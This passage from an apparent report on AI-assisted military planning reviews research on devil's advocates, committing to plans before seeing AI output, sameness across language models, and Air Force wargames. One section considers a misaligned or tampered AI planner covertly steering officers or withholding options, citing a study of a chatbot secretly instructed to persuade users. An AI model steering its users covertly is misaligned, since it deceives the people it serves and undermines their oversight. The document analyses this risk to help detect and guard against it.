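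The advocate may also not try very hard. *Creating contrarian teams*, a Business Standard extract from a book by Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie, argues that an appointed dissenter has little to gain by pressing the case. Low effort can't explain Nemeth's results, since the script was the same for everyone, but it would add to the problem in a headquarters.

Assigned dissent can also give false reassurance. The 2017 RAND report *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, by Artner, Girven and Bruce, cites academic studies in which a devil's advocate sometimes increased people's confidence in the explanation they already preferred. A commander may likewise trust a plan more because it survived a challenge that nobody took seriously.

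Suppose a commander orders a major to oppose the machine's plan for a northern crossing by arguing for the southern bridge. The major's colleagues may treat the argument as an exercise, spend the meeting thinking of replies, and leave more certain of the northern plan. The commander would do better to have every officer write down a preferred plan before the discussion, as the students did with the pilots. The commander could then ask those who differ to explain why, without calling any of them the devil's advocate.

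If everyone prefers the machine's plan, it is still worth assigning someone to argue against it. That person should rely on evidence that others can check, because a photograph of trucks on a bridge is equally strong evidence whoever presents it. Sunstein and Hastie would rather give people roles as experts with different knowledge. An engineer whom the commander asks to speak as an engineer does not have to pretend to hold a view.

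Appointing a devil's advocate does not necessarily weaken existing disagreement. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, studied groups that repeatedly divided money between two alternatives. Groups whose members really disagreed and that also used a devil's advocate were less inclined to keep backing a losing choice. Combining the two could help a staff that has spent hours on an AI's plan, although persisting with a plan that is going badly is sometimes right.

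Another approach is to pick people who already tend to dissent. McIntyre, Hales and Moon (2026), in *Who Plays Devil's Advocate?*, developed a 26-item questionnaire to measure that tendency and validated it in four studies with 1,481 people in total. They note that little is known about when and why people play devil's advocate.

In all these experiments, the dissenter opposed other people's views. Opposing software might be easier, because software has no rank and can't be offended. But opposing it might also be harder if the major's colleagues trust the software more than they trust the major.

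### Writing ideas down alone

People also produce more ideas if they start alone. In 1958, Donald Taylor and colleagues at Yale compared groups of four who brainstormed together with sets of four people who worked alone. The combined lists of four people working alone contained nearly twice as many different ideas as a group's list. In 1987, Michael Diehl and Wolfgang Stroebe found a cause for much of this difference. Only one member of a group can speak at a time, and the others forget or drop their ideas while they wait.

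Coulthart (2015), in *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, reached a similar conclusion for intelligence work. His review of techniques for analysts drew on a random sample of more than 2,000 studies and found that face-to-face collaboration reduces creativity. A very small experiment, with 21 graduate students in intelligence studies, suggested the same. The review also found moderate to strong evidence in favour of devil's advocacy. In Valacich and Schwenk's experiment, groups communicating by computer considered more solutions than groups meeting in person, but needed more rounds of voting to agree.

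This supports having officers write alone in the procedure for sealed plans. More ideas don't ensure that a staff picks a good one, but they make it less likely that a plan such as the southern crossing is left out. The staff must then discuss the lists fully, or the idea that only one officer had will get the least attention.

### Time, rank and working together afterwards

Almost everyone Artner and colleagues interviewed said many analysts find such techniques too slow, especially when deadlines are short. Coulthart's survey of 80 analysts at one US intelligence agency casts some doubt on whether lack of time explains why analysts don't use them. A third of those surveyed never used the techniques, and use had no statistically significant relation to time pressure. It was more closely related to training.

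Disagreement added about eleven minutes to the students' discussions, which even a Marine unit with six hours to plan could spare. But the students were choosing among four candidates whom someone else had already described, so the experiment is better evidence about the time needed to discuss options than about the time needed to create them.

Rank is a bigger obstacle to applying these results. The students were equals and had to reach a unanimous decision, so one person who disagreed could hold up the other two. A commander can hear a dissenter out and decide otherwise. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues also note that people in organizations often keep differing views to themselves. An assigned role may help here because it gives a captain permission to contradict a colonel, an advantage that experiments with equals can't detect. An experiment with real differences in rank could address the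 open question of whether that permission is worth more than the loss of sincerity.

Staff officers also have to keep working together. Kasi (2018), in *Implications of an Assigned Devil's Advocate Role in a Negotiations Context*, had 148 people work in groups of four on the Lost at Sea survival problem. Groups with an assigned devil's advocate reached more accurate solutions but felt less cohesive, while trust did not change significantly. Kasi suggests that the method suits groups that meet once better than lasting ones. A headquarters could borrow its dissenter from another unit for a single plan, much as the reviewers of the bin Laden evidence came from outside the CIA team. The visitor would not have to keep working with people who resented the dissent, but would lack some of the staff specialists' knowledge.

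## Experiments on thinking before seeing machine output

People who think before they see an AI's answer produce first drafts that are less influenced by it. Many move towards the AI's answer once they see it, and whether that helps depends largely on how good the AI is. The experiments behind these findings mostly used online volunteers or medical specialists working alone on short tasks.

### Three ideas before the chatbot opens

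An experiment on writing used the procedure most like a sealed plan. Qin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Timing Matters*, asked 60 people to think of arguments for a claim about health, such as "urine makes a jellyfish sting worse". Half could use the language model GPT-4 from the start. The other half had to write and save at least three ideas of their own before the software let them use GPT-4.

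The researchers then compared the wording of each person's ideas with the model's suggestions. People who used the model from the start scored 0.90 for similarity on average, and those who thought first scored 0.65, a difference of about three-quarters of a standard deviation. Part of this gap comes from the experiment's design, because the second group's lists included ideas they had written before the model suggested anything. The experiment therefore shows that thinking first preserves people's own ideas, but not that those people resisted the model's suggestions once they saw them.

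The people who thought first also felt more ownership of the result, rating it 5.0 on a seven-point scale, against 4.0 in the other group. One participant who began with the model felt "like there is no point in putting in the thought, time, or work." Planners who feel this way about their own plan will probably not argue hard for it. But a strong sense of ownership could also lead a staff to defend a bad plan.

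Participants who thought first took about two minutes longer. They listed 5.6 ideas on average, compared with 3.9 in the other group, but chance could explain the difference (p = 0.063). The variety of ideas within each person's list did not differ significantly, but this does not show whether many people using the same model come to produce similar ideas. Qin and colleagues did not score the quality of the ideas and told participants not to worry about whether they were factual.

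### What people read first

An early answer affects how people use the information that follows. In *Bias by Necessity*, Wu, Guo and Yiu (2026) asked 289 people for estimates such as the length of the Mississippi, and gave them a number that was clearly too high or too low. Some saw the number before reading background information and others saw it afterwards. On the researchers' index, 0 means the estimate equals the misleading number, and 1 means it is as far from that number as the truth is. The index averaged 0.51 when the number came first and 0.68 when it came after the background.

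In a second experiment, the order mattered more when people had to remember six digits while they worked than when they had to remember two. A tired staff handling several tasks may therefore be more vulnerable than a rested one. However, the misleading numbers people were shown did not come from an AI.

Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, tested whether an AI summary influences people differently when they read it before or after the texts it summarizes. They asked 278 people to judge Amazon products, such as a camera and a dog leash, using an AI summary and four customer reviews. The summary moved opinions by about 0.9 points on a five-point scale when it came before the reviews and by about 0.4 when it came after them. The reviews had about the same influence in either position. When the summary and the reviews conflicted, people moved further towards the reviews.

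For a headquarters, the reviews are like the original intelligence reports, and the summary is like the machine's digest. The result is fairly encouraging, because it suggests that officers who start with the digest can still correct their view by reading the reports. But the experiment showed everyone both the reviews and the summary, whereas a busy officer may stop at the digest. Officers' accounts of what influenced them would also be unreliable. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the summary had the larger influence in about 28 percent of cases, but people ranked it as more helpful than the reviews in only 16 percent.

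An AI's answer can also stop people from admitting they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports experiments that asked people about small visual details in films, chosen because the AI model used nearly always got them wrong. In one experiment, people without AI declined to answer 35 percent of the questions. When the software displayed the AI's answer automatically, people declined 1 percent. Paying them for correct answers and fining them for wrong ones raised the share only to 7 percent. In another experiment, access to the AI more than doubled people's confidence, while their share of correct answers fell from 28 to 10 percent.

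Planners who want to think first should also list what they don't know before they open the machine's output. In a mission analysis, the sentence "We don't know whether the southern bridge will bear trucks" gives someone a reason to send a patrol. If the staff have already seen output that lists the bridge as unusable, they may never write that sentence.

### Measuring the move towards the machine

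Psychologists use the weight of advice to measure how far people move from their first estimate towards someone else's:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

Suppose an engineer thinks a brigade will need 10 hours to cross the river, and the AI planner's estimate is 6. If the engineer then settles on 8 hours, the weight of advice is (8 − 10) / (6 − 10) = 0.5.

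| Engineer's final estimate | Weight of advice | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 0 | Ignores the AI |
| 9 hours | 0.25 | Moves a quarter of the way |
| 8 hours | 0.5 | Splits the difference |
| 6 hours | 1 | Adopts the AI's estimate |
| 11 hours | −0.25 | Moves away from the AI |

A high weight is not in itself a sign of bias. If the engineer's errors and the AI's are unrelated and neither leans high or low, the most accurate final estimate gives the AI a weight of

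h² / (h² + a²),

where h is the typical size of the engineer's error and a is the typical size of the AI's. If both are usually off by 2 hours, the best weight is 0.5. If the AI is usually off by 4 hours, it falls to 4 / (4 + 16) = 0.2. The engineer goes wrong by giving the AI more weight than its record justifies, or less.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. Two weeks later, the experts judged the same images with an AI's estimate on the screen. In a statistical model of the later answers, the experts' own first estimates had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's had 0.44. In earlier research cited in the paper, people gave advice from others a weight of only about 0.3.

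The experts had a ten-second countdown for half the images. The countdown raised the AI's weight from 0.41 to 0.48 and lowered the weight of the experts' own estimates from 0.57 to 0.50, so the AI counted for almost as much as the expert. More experienced experts relied on the AI somewhat less.

These weights may overstate the AI's influence. No group judged the images a second time without AI, so some of the change in answers may have come from looking again. The two-week gap was also long enough for many experts to forget their first answers, whereas a staff can reread its sealed plan.

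The AI made the experts more accurate on average. Their typical error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with the countdown. The results look worse on the practical question of whether a sample contained the 25 percent of tumour cells that a DNA test requires. In 38 of the 560 AI-aided estimates (7 percent), an expert followed the AI from the right side of that threshold to the wrong side. The reverse happened in only 29. Planners face similar thresholds. An AI could improve a staff's average estimate of how much weight bridges can bear and still lead it to misjudge a bridge whose limit is close to the weight of a tank.

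### Whether a first answer survives

People may still drop an answer they committed to before hearing an AI's. In *What's the Difference?* (2026), a study of spoken AI advice on self-diagnosis, 81 people chose a diagnosis before they heard the AI's. They changed it in 46 percent of the trials in which the AI contradicted them and 1 percent of those in which it agreed. After a contradiction, they took only six seconds on average to decide. A staff that had spent hours on a plan would probably give it up less easily.

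People are less likely to abandon a first answer when they are more confident in it. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) had 27 people solve visual puzzles, rate their confidence from 1 to 5, and then see an AI's answer. Each extra point of confidence was associated with about 42 percent lower odds of adopting an AI answer that conflicted with their own. For someone with an even chance of switching, one more point of confidence would lower that chance to about 37 percent. The analysis was exploratory and the sample was small.

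The participants' confidence was not a good guide to their accuracy. They rated their confidence at 3.7 on average but solved 37 percent of the puzzles alone. Seeing the AI's answers raised their accuracy to 50 percent, still far below the AI's accuracy of about 76 percent. They would therefore have done better by accepting its answers more often. An explanation of the AI's answer then raised their confidence but not their accuracy.

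The most serious challenge to planning before seeing AI output comes from a trial with doctors. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) gave 70 doctors difficult cases based on real patients. Some saw an AI's analysis before answering, while others answered first and revised after seeing it. Those who saw the analysis first scored 85 percent overall and the others scored 82 percent, a difference that chance could explain. But the AI-first group did 8.9 percentage points better on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that most resemble a commander's decision.

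The doctors who answered first scored 75 percent before they saw the AI's output. When they revised, their scores for diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. They would have done worse by keeping their original answers, because the AI alone scored at least as well as either group using it. Thinking first is more likely to help where the machine's record is weaker or unknown, as it would be for a future war.

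Everett and colleagues also found that the doctors' answers influenced the AI. Doctors who answered first pasted their answers into the AI along with the case. The researchers had instructed the AI to analyse the case independently before considering the doctor's answer. In a sample of these cases, the AI's list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent when the AI had seen no doctor's answer. A headquarters should therefore keep its sealed plan out of the AI planner until the AI has produced its own options. Otherwise, the two may agree because the AI copied the staff.

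The experiments suggest that committing to a plan before seeing the machine's protects the first draft well but the final decision only partly. If the planners revise their plan after seeing the machine's, the commander should receive both the sealed and revised versions, which can make up for some of this weakness.

### Forcing people to think

Software designers have tried to build this kind of delay into their products. A cognitive forcing function is a feature meant to stop users from accepting an answer too quickly, for instance by withholding the AI's suggestion until they have made a choice. The idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" serve the same purpose.

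Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) ran the best-known early test, reported in *To Trust or to Think*. They asked 199 people to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in pictures of meals, with help from a simulated AI that was right 75 percent of the time. On the questions the AI got wrong, people without AI chose correctly 49 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent for those who saw the AI's suggestion with an explanation and 27 percent for those whom the software forced to think. Forced thinking thus recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to the AI's errors. Over all the questions, it did no better than explanations. The forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that committing to an answer works better than, say, waiting for the AI's.

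Later results have been mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study with 373 participants in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence, particularly among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) comes closer to planning by applying the method to the plans an AI draws up before it helps with a piece of writing. Its review of earlier work reports that the designs that reduced overreliance most also frustrated users most.

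People who review a machine's work afterwards may let errors through when correcting them takes effort. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check emissions figures that they were told an AI had extracted from company reports. Participants accepted more wrong figures when they had to supply a correction for each error they flagged. Bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect, but people who were sceptical of AI caught more errors. A planner who rejects the machine's route must likewise redo the timings and the supply plan, which is a reason not to look too hard for faults. Staff who plan first do much of this work before they see the machine's plan, so accepting it saves them less effort.

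### How much hidden steering can achieve

In the experiments described so far, people could see the AI's answer. A misaligned AI planner, or one that an enemy had tampered with, might instead try to steer a staff without the staff noticing. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested covert steering over a longer period than most experiments. They gave 3,160 people a chatbot for everyday use. For eight weeks, the chatbot covertly argued against some users' views of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever a conversation allowed it.

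The covert arguments moved opinion on basic income by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 0.36. On one specific proposal, the researchers estimated the shifts at 1 and 21 percentage points. The covert effect was weak partly because the subject seldom came up. Forty percent of people whose chatbot had the covert instruction never saw it mention basic income. Even those who saw its arguments moved only an estimated 0.07 standard deviations.

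Users would go to an AI planner for a plan, so the request itself would create an opportunity to influence them. A side experiment by Velez and colleagues is a closer match to this situation. They paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which they instructed to present social media favourably to some of them. Opinion moved by 0.17 standard deviations, enough to move an average person from the 50th to about the 57th percentile, and more than half of the shift remained three weeks later. If planners responded similarly, slanted advice could change a close decision but would seldom overturn a clear one.

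These figures probably understate what a machine planner could do by leaving things out. The chatbot had to argue people out of views they already held, but a staff starts with no view about where to cross a river. A machine could steer it away from the southern bridge by never mentioning the bridge. Velez and colleagues point out that covert persuasion must appear in what a chatbot writes, so auditors could find it by comparing answers to the same prompt. Omissions are harder to find this way, because every answer may leave out the same thing. The staff's sealed plan gives auditors something else to compare with the machine's plan.

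Participants rated the covertly persuasive chatbot as slightly more biased than the ordinary one and were less willing to keep using it. They could stop using it when the study ended, but an officer may not be free to stop using a headquarters' planning system.

### From estimates and essays to war plans

Some parts of a plan are numerical estimates, such as how long a crossing will take or how many trucks a brigade needs. For these, the weight of advice is a sensible measure, and a headquarters could calculate it from its own records if officers wrote down a figure before seeing the machine's. Moving halfway toward the machine's figure is often reasonable, but a compromise between two main ideas can be disastrous. A staff undecided between a northern and a southern crossing might send one brigade to each and have too little artillery and bridging equipment at both.

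Qin and colleagues' result is most useful for the beginning of course of action development, when a staff wants many possibilities and has not yet worked any of them out, much like someone listing ideas for an essay. But their participants could add a good suggestion to their list without giving anything up, whereas a staff that adopts a new main idea has to rework the rest of the plan. Qin and colleagues also warn that timing may have different effects in more complex tasks.

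The doctors' task is the closest to military planning, since it required several connected judgments and a choice of what to do next. But the doctors all received a complete written case, and nobody was trying to deceive them. Planners must decide which reports to trust and what else to find out, while the enemy acts to make their answers wrong.

Working as a group could also change the results in either direction. Officers who have agreed on a plan in front of one another may be slower to abandon it than someone working alone. But one colonel who prefers the machine's plan can sway the whole staff, a pressure that the volunteers did not face because they worked alone.

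The experiments also did not test most of machine framing. The researchers set the question themselves, whether it concerned a jellyfish sting, a tissue sample or a patient, and varied only when or how people saw an AI's response to it. The results therefore don't show how much it helps to commit to an answer first when a machine has already drafted the mission analysis, as it had for the brigade staff from the 101st Airborne.

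## Whether a second AI can supply the rival plan

A headquarters that can't spare people for a rival plan could ask a second AI for one. It could give the order to a different large language model (LLM), ask the same model again with different instructions, or have an AI argue against the first plan. Each takes minutes, far less time than a red team needs. A second AI will often add something, but usually less than one might expect from the number of new plans, because models tend to give the same answers. Researchers have tested this on metaphors, stories, one-word answers and group decisions, which are only distantly related to military plans.

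### Measuring how alike two plans are

Researchers usually compare texts by converting each one into a list of numbers, called an embedding. The software that does this gives similar lists to texts with similar meanings. The cosine similarity of two lists, a and b, is

(a · b) / (|a| × |b|),

where a · b means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results, and |a| is the square root of the sum of a's squared numbers. Identical texts score 1, and texts with nothing in common score about 0.

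Real embeddings often have more than a thousand numbers, none with a simple meaning. Suppose instead that an embedding has only three numbers, which measure how much a plan concerns river crossings in general, a floating bridge in the north, and the road bridge in the south.

| Plan | Embedding | Similarity to plan A |
|---|---|---|
| A: cross in the north tonight | (4, 2, 0) | 1.00 |
| B: cross in the north at dawn | (4, 3, 0) | 0.98 |
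| D: cross by the southern bridge | (4, 0, 2) | 0.80 |

Plan D is a true rival, but it scores 0.80 because both plans are about crossing the same river. A staff comparing plans would learn more by counting the main ideas and key assumptions in them.

### Why models may overlook the same option

An LLM learns by predicting the next word in a huge collection of text. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025), in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, argue that this favours common answers over rare ones. Models trained on similar text will therefore tend to favour the same answers. If most of the training text about destroyed bridges goes on to describe floating ones, several models may propose a floating bridge and none may raise the option of repairing the old one.

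Later training strengthens the tendency. In *The One-Word Census* (2026), Parikh tested open models with published versions from different stages of training. One model gave the most common answer to simple requests 23 percent of the time before it was trained on example responses, and 54 percent afterwards. Part of that increase came from the model learning to answer requests at all. But before training on example responses, the models already ranked the most common answer first in more than half of the categories, so the preference seems to start with the text they first learned from.

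### How alike the models are

The best-known evidence comes from Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*. They put 100 open-ended requests, such as one for a metaphor about time, to more than 70 models and collected 50 answers to each request from every model. In 79 percent of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Different models' answers to the same request had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for answers to unrelated requests. Jiang and colleagues warn that combining several models may add little variety.

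Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that answers to unrelated requests are too easy a comparison. Two answers to the same request share a subject and usually a style, just as plans A and D share a river. They looked instead at pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 percent of them scored above 0.8, depending on the method used to sort the ideas. In Jiang and colleagues' data, 61 percent of pairs scored above 0.8, even with a setting meant to increase variety. Answering the same question therefore explains much of the similarity, but not all of it.

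Both teams found that different AI models often give similar answers, which is the point that matters most to a planner. Jiang and colleagues described the metaphors about time as forming two groups, rivers and weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues had an AI label what each metaphor compared time to, and found one dominant idea and many rare ones. A river appeared in 90 percent of the answers they obtained from the original study, which came from 43 models. They note that people have compared time to a river since antiquity, so human writers might converge on it too. They tried to collect human answers for comparison but suspected that AI wrote most of the submissions.

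Parikh's census includes a human comparison and counts identical words instead of using embeddings. Parikh asked 105 models to name one example from each of 96 categories, repeating most questions eight times per model. "Oak" made up 95 percent of the models' answers for trees, whereas only 31 percent of people in an older survey named it first. Across the 20 categories that the survey also covered, the top answer's share averaged 69 percent among the models and 36 percent among the people. The comparison is imperfect because the people were American students in about 2004, who listed as many examples as they could.

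The answers the models leave out matter more for planning than the ones they favour. Orange was the first fruit that came to mind for 14 percent of the students, but the models named it in only 3 of 828 answers. So an option that many people would think of at once can be nearly absent from the answers of a hundred models. People also share habits, but different ones. When asked for a country, two-thirds of the students named the United States, while the models almost never did.

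Working through a map and an order takes more thought than naming a tree, but the census gives little evidence that more reasoning would make a model search more widely. Parikh could switch off step-by-step reasoning in 25 of the models, and 22 of them gave more conventional answers with it on. Newer models were not consistently more varied either.

### Different prompts and personas

A second AI asked for an unusual plan may give the same one that many other models would give. When Parikh asked 44 models for an unusual fruit, they named 12 different ones, compared with 4 when asked for any fruit, but durian and rambutan made up 78 percent of the answers. Similarly, when models avoided "ketchup" as a condiment, 91 percent of their answers were "mustard".

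Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of the request for a metaphor, including one that told the model to consider what most models would write and then do something else. The rewordings made the answers' embeddings more varied, and the strongest cut the most common idea's share from 48 percent to about 35 percent of the answers the researchers could classify. The effective number of ideas, which counts rare ideas less than common ones, rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, an increase that chance could explain. Different instructions can therefore make the most common idea less frequent without adding many new ones.

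A persona is a description of an invented person for the model to play, such as a cautious engineer or an aggressive cavalry officer. In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, Dong and Yakura (2026) built personas from the real backgrounds of people who had written metaphors for their experiment, then had three models write metaphors as those personas. Every set of simulated metaphors was less varied than every human set, and the most varied simulated set reached 75 percent of the variety that people achieved without AI. Making the models' word choices more random helped only up to a point. At the highest setting, one model's answers became more varied, but one word in seven was gibberish. Stronger models existed by late 2026 and might do better.

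Wan and Kalman (2025), in *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation*, got a more hopeful result. They followed up on an experiment by Doshi and Hauser (2024), in which people who received story ideas from an AI wrote stories that were more alike. Doshi and Hauser had generated all the ideas with the same prompt. Wan and Kalman instead had ten personas, including a comedy lover from the Caribbean, write 30 plots each, and offered these to their participants.

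| Change in similarity compared with writers who had no AI ideas (100-point scale) | One AI idea | Up to five AI ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Doshi and Hauser, one prompt | +0.87 | +0.72 |
| Wan and Kalman, ten personas | −0.49 | −0.36 |

Wan and Kalman had only 97 stories, so chance could explain both of the decreases they found. But a 95 percent confidence interval calculated from their figures for one idea runs from about −1.4 to +0.5, which includes a small loss of variety but not one as large as Doshi and Hauser found. A greater weakness is that none of Wan and Kalman's participants received ideas from a single prompt, so other differences between the two experiments may have contributed to the different results.

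The two persona studies are compatible because people wrote the final stories in Wan and Kalman's experiment, while Dong and Yakura's personas worked alone. Personas may therefore help by giving human planners different starting points, but a set of AI officers is a poor substitute for real ones.

### When every staff uses the same model

Dong and Yakura also compared people who wrote without AI, people who received ideas from it, and people who used it only to explain their own metaphors. Those who received ideas wrote more similar metaphors, while those who used AI only for explanations lost little or no variety. But AI ideas raised individual writers' ratings, so each writer had a reason to use them.

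A division could face the same conflict. If five brigade staffs ask the same AI planner how to cross a river, each may get a better plan than it would have written alone, but all five plans may depend on the same kind of crossing. No brigade would notice, because each sees only its own plan. An enemy with access to a similar commercial model could also ask it what a division in that position would do.

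Having officers supply the main idea and the AI work out the details should avoid most of this loss. However, when Dong and Yakura compared the metaphors together with their AI-polished explanations, the texts were again more alike than those of people working without AI. Two plans with different ideas may likewise read so similarly that a busy commander misses the difference.

### AI devil's advocates

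An AI devil's advocate has no career to protect and can object at every meeting without tiring. In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested one in an experiment where 120 small groups predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend. Each person made a prediction alone, saw one from a different AI, and then discussed the case with the others. The devil's advocate, a language model, challenged the AI's prediction in some groups and the majority's view in others. It either opened the discussion with a few criticisms or replied to people throughout.

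Only the version that challenged the AI and kept replying made the groups significantly more accurate. The gain was small, about 0.14 standard deviations, and only just reached the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.047) in a test of four versions. The improvement came mainly from cases like those the first AI had trained on. Chiang and colleagues had deliberately included an unfamiliar kind of case, on which that AI was right only 37.5 percent of the time. The devil's advocate helped little with these cases, where a staff would most want a warning. As with human devil's advocates, the process was unpopular, and the groups with the best results rated their own performance and teamwork lowest.

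An AI can also help a group without proposing or opposing a plan. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) gave 138 groups of three a hiring problem in which each member held different facts. In two-thirds of the groups, an AI summarized the discussion, prompted quiet members and played devil's advocate when agreement came too quickly. All three members chose the right candidate in 57 percent of the groups with the AI and 33 percent of those without it. The AI had not seen the candidates' ratings, so it could not have worked out the answer and passed it on.

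This is promising for a staff in which only the engineer knows some important fact about the bridge. But the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from devil's advocacy and how much from the summaries and prompts. The AI also made groups more likely to vote unanimously, so some of the improvement may reflect greater agreement. A staff that wants to keep a rival plan under consideration should therefore be wary of such a tool.

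*Beyond Recommender* (2024) compared using an AI as a devil's advocate with using it to recommend an answer or to analyse the options. When the AI performed poorly, analysis could work better than a recommendation. A headquarters unsure of its second model might therefore ask it for the arguments for and against each plan rather than a recommendation.

None of those groups had a chain of command. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a military staff by putting three "seniors" and one "junior" in each of 24 groups. The seniors could decide whether the junior got a bonus, and the instructions led the two ranks to prefer different options. Counterarguments from an AI left juniors more satisfied but hardly changed the final decisions. Across the experiment, groups chose the seniors' preferred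 option about 80 percent of the time.

Some juniors could also send objections privately to the AI, which reworded them and posted them as its own. The researchers meant this to protect juniors, but it made them feel less safe speaking up. They rated their safety 3.2 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.3 without AI. They watched the seniors dismiss their arguments as a machine's. One senior explained, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." Only 12 juniors used this version, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

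In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), one junior participant said they felt less alone in disagreeing when an AI played devil's advocate, while another saw no point in the extra effort if the outcome stayed the same. An AI's objection might have more effect if a named officer had to adopt it and the planners had to answer that officer in writing.

### When a second AI adds variety, and what it cannot check

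How much a second AI adds depends on what it shares with the first. Nobody has published a comparison for military planning, so the table gives reasonable expectations.

| Source of the rival plan | What can differ | What probably stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, new prompt or persona | Emphasis and some ideas | Training, supplier and any steering |
| Another supplier's model, working from the first AI's mission analysis | The model's habits | Problem statement, tasks and assumptions |
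| Another supplier's model, working from the original order and reports | Habits and reading of the order | Much of the training text; errors in the reports |
| People working from the original order and reports | Ideas, experience and outside contacts | Doctrine; errors in the reports until someone checks them |

Changing suppliers is sensible but probably makes only a modest difference. In Parikh's census, 56 of the 93 models with relatives from the same family gave answers closest to a relative's, compared with about 43 expected if families had no rare answers in common. The much larger pattern was that models from more than twenty laboratories mostly gave the same answers. In the earlier probability model, the misses of two AI planners from different companies may therefore still be highly correlated. If both recommend crossing in the north, the commander should be only slightly more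 confident than if one had.

A second AI adds most when a person gives it something different to work with. An officer could send the original order to another supplier's model and tell it that the first plan's most important assumption is false. If the first plan assumed that the southern bridge could not carry tanks, the officer would say that it can, and almost any capable model would then draft a plan to use it. This is dialectical inquiry with a machine doing the drafting. It takes very little effort, but someone still has to notice that the bridge matters.

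Deliberate steering is a harder problem. If the first AI planner withheld an option to serve some goal of its own, another copy of it might withhold the same option, whatever persona it played. There is no obvious reason an independently built model would do the same, so it might expose the gap. But a headquarters can't easily tell how independent two models are. Jiang and colleagues suggest that suppliers may share data sources, or that some models may have learned from text that others wrote. An enemy could also mislead both models by tampering with a database they share. None of these experiments included an AI that was trying to deceive its users into a particular decision.

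A human team that works from the original reports can guard against these shared risks because it can also look outside the data. If a damage report lists a bridge as unusable, every model that reads the report will plan without the bridge, but an officer can telephone the engineer who wrote it to check.

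## Military trials of human and machine planning

Armed forces have compared human and machine planning in several trials since 2025. The machines were much faster in every trial that measured speed, and in one trial the best machine's plans were also far sounder. The organizers mostly wanted to know whether AI could do a staff's work, so they measured speed and whether the plans were workable. They did not set out to learn whether people would think of something the machine had missed.

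### DASH-2 and 300 answers to each problem

The most detailed figures come from the US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Its participants are air battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight and decide in minutes, whereas a division may plan for days. According to DefenseScoop's *Air Force experimenting with AI microservices during new battle management wargame series* (2025), battle managers first work through a scenario with their usual tools to set a baseline. Software developers watch them, spend two weeks building tools for one part of the job, and test these in similar scenarios.

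In the DASH-2 wargame in July 2025, six companies and one Air Force team built tools for choosing weapons for targets. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), people using traditional methods made three courses of action (COAs) in about 16 minutes, while AI tools made ten in about eight seconds, or 400 times as many per minute. But Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, said the machines made recommendations sixteen times faster, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025). The two figures probably measure different things, but nobody has published how either was timed.

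Two of the tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. That is about 300 solutions per problem every three minutes, so a battle manager would have had about 0.6 seconds to read each one. The tools ranked their solutions, and the ranking presumably determined which ones people looked at. The number of solutions is also a poor measure of the number of different ideas. For example, five aircraft, four weapons, three routes and five launch times give 300 combinations, but all of them are air strikes on the same target.

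At least one participant did learn of new options. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger told DefenseScoop that he would normally think of a crewed reconnaissance aircraft when he needed to investigate something, but that a space system might do the job without endangering a crew. He valued software that could suggest options "you wouldn't have otherwise thought of". This is the best evidence from DASH that a machine can lead a planner to consider more options. However, the scenario included Army, Navy and space systems that he had not trained with, so a good briefing on them might have taught him the same things.

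Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the programme, told reporters that the AI's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". The errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) nevertheless reported that the software was about as accurate as people. These accounts can both be true, because people also make mistakes and the tools varied. One company's recommendations were valid only about 70 percent of the time, although a single fix would have raised this to more than 90 percent.

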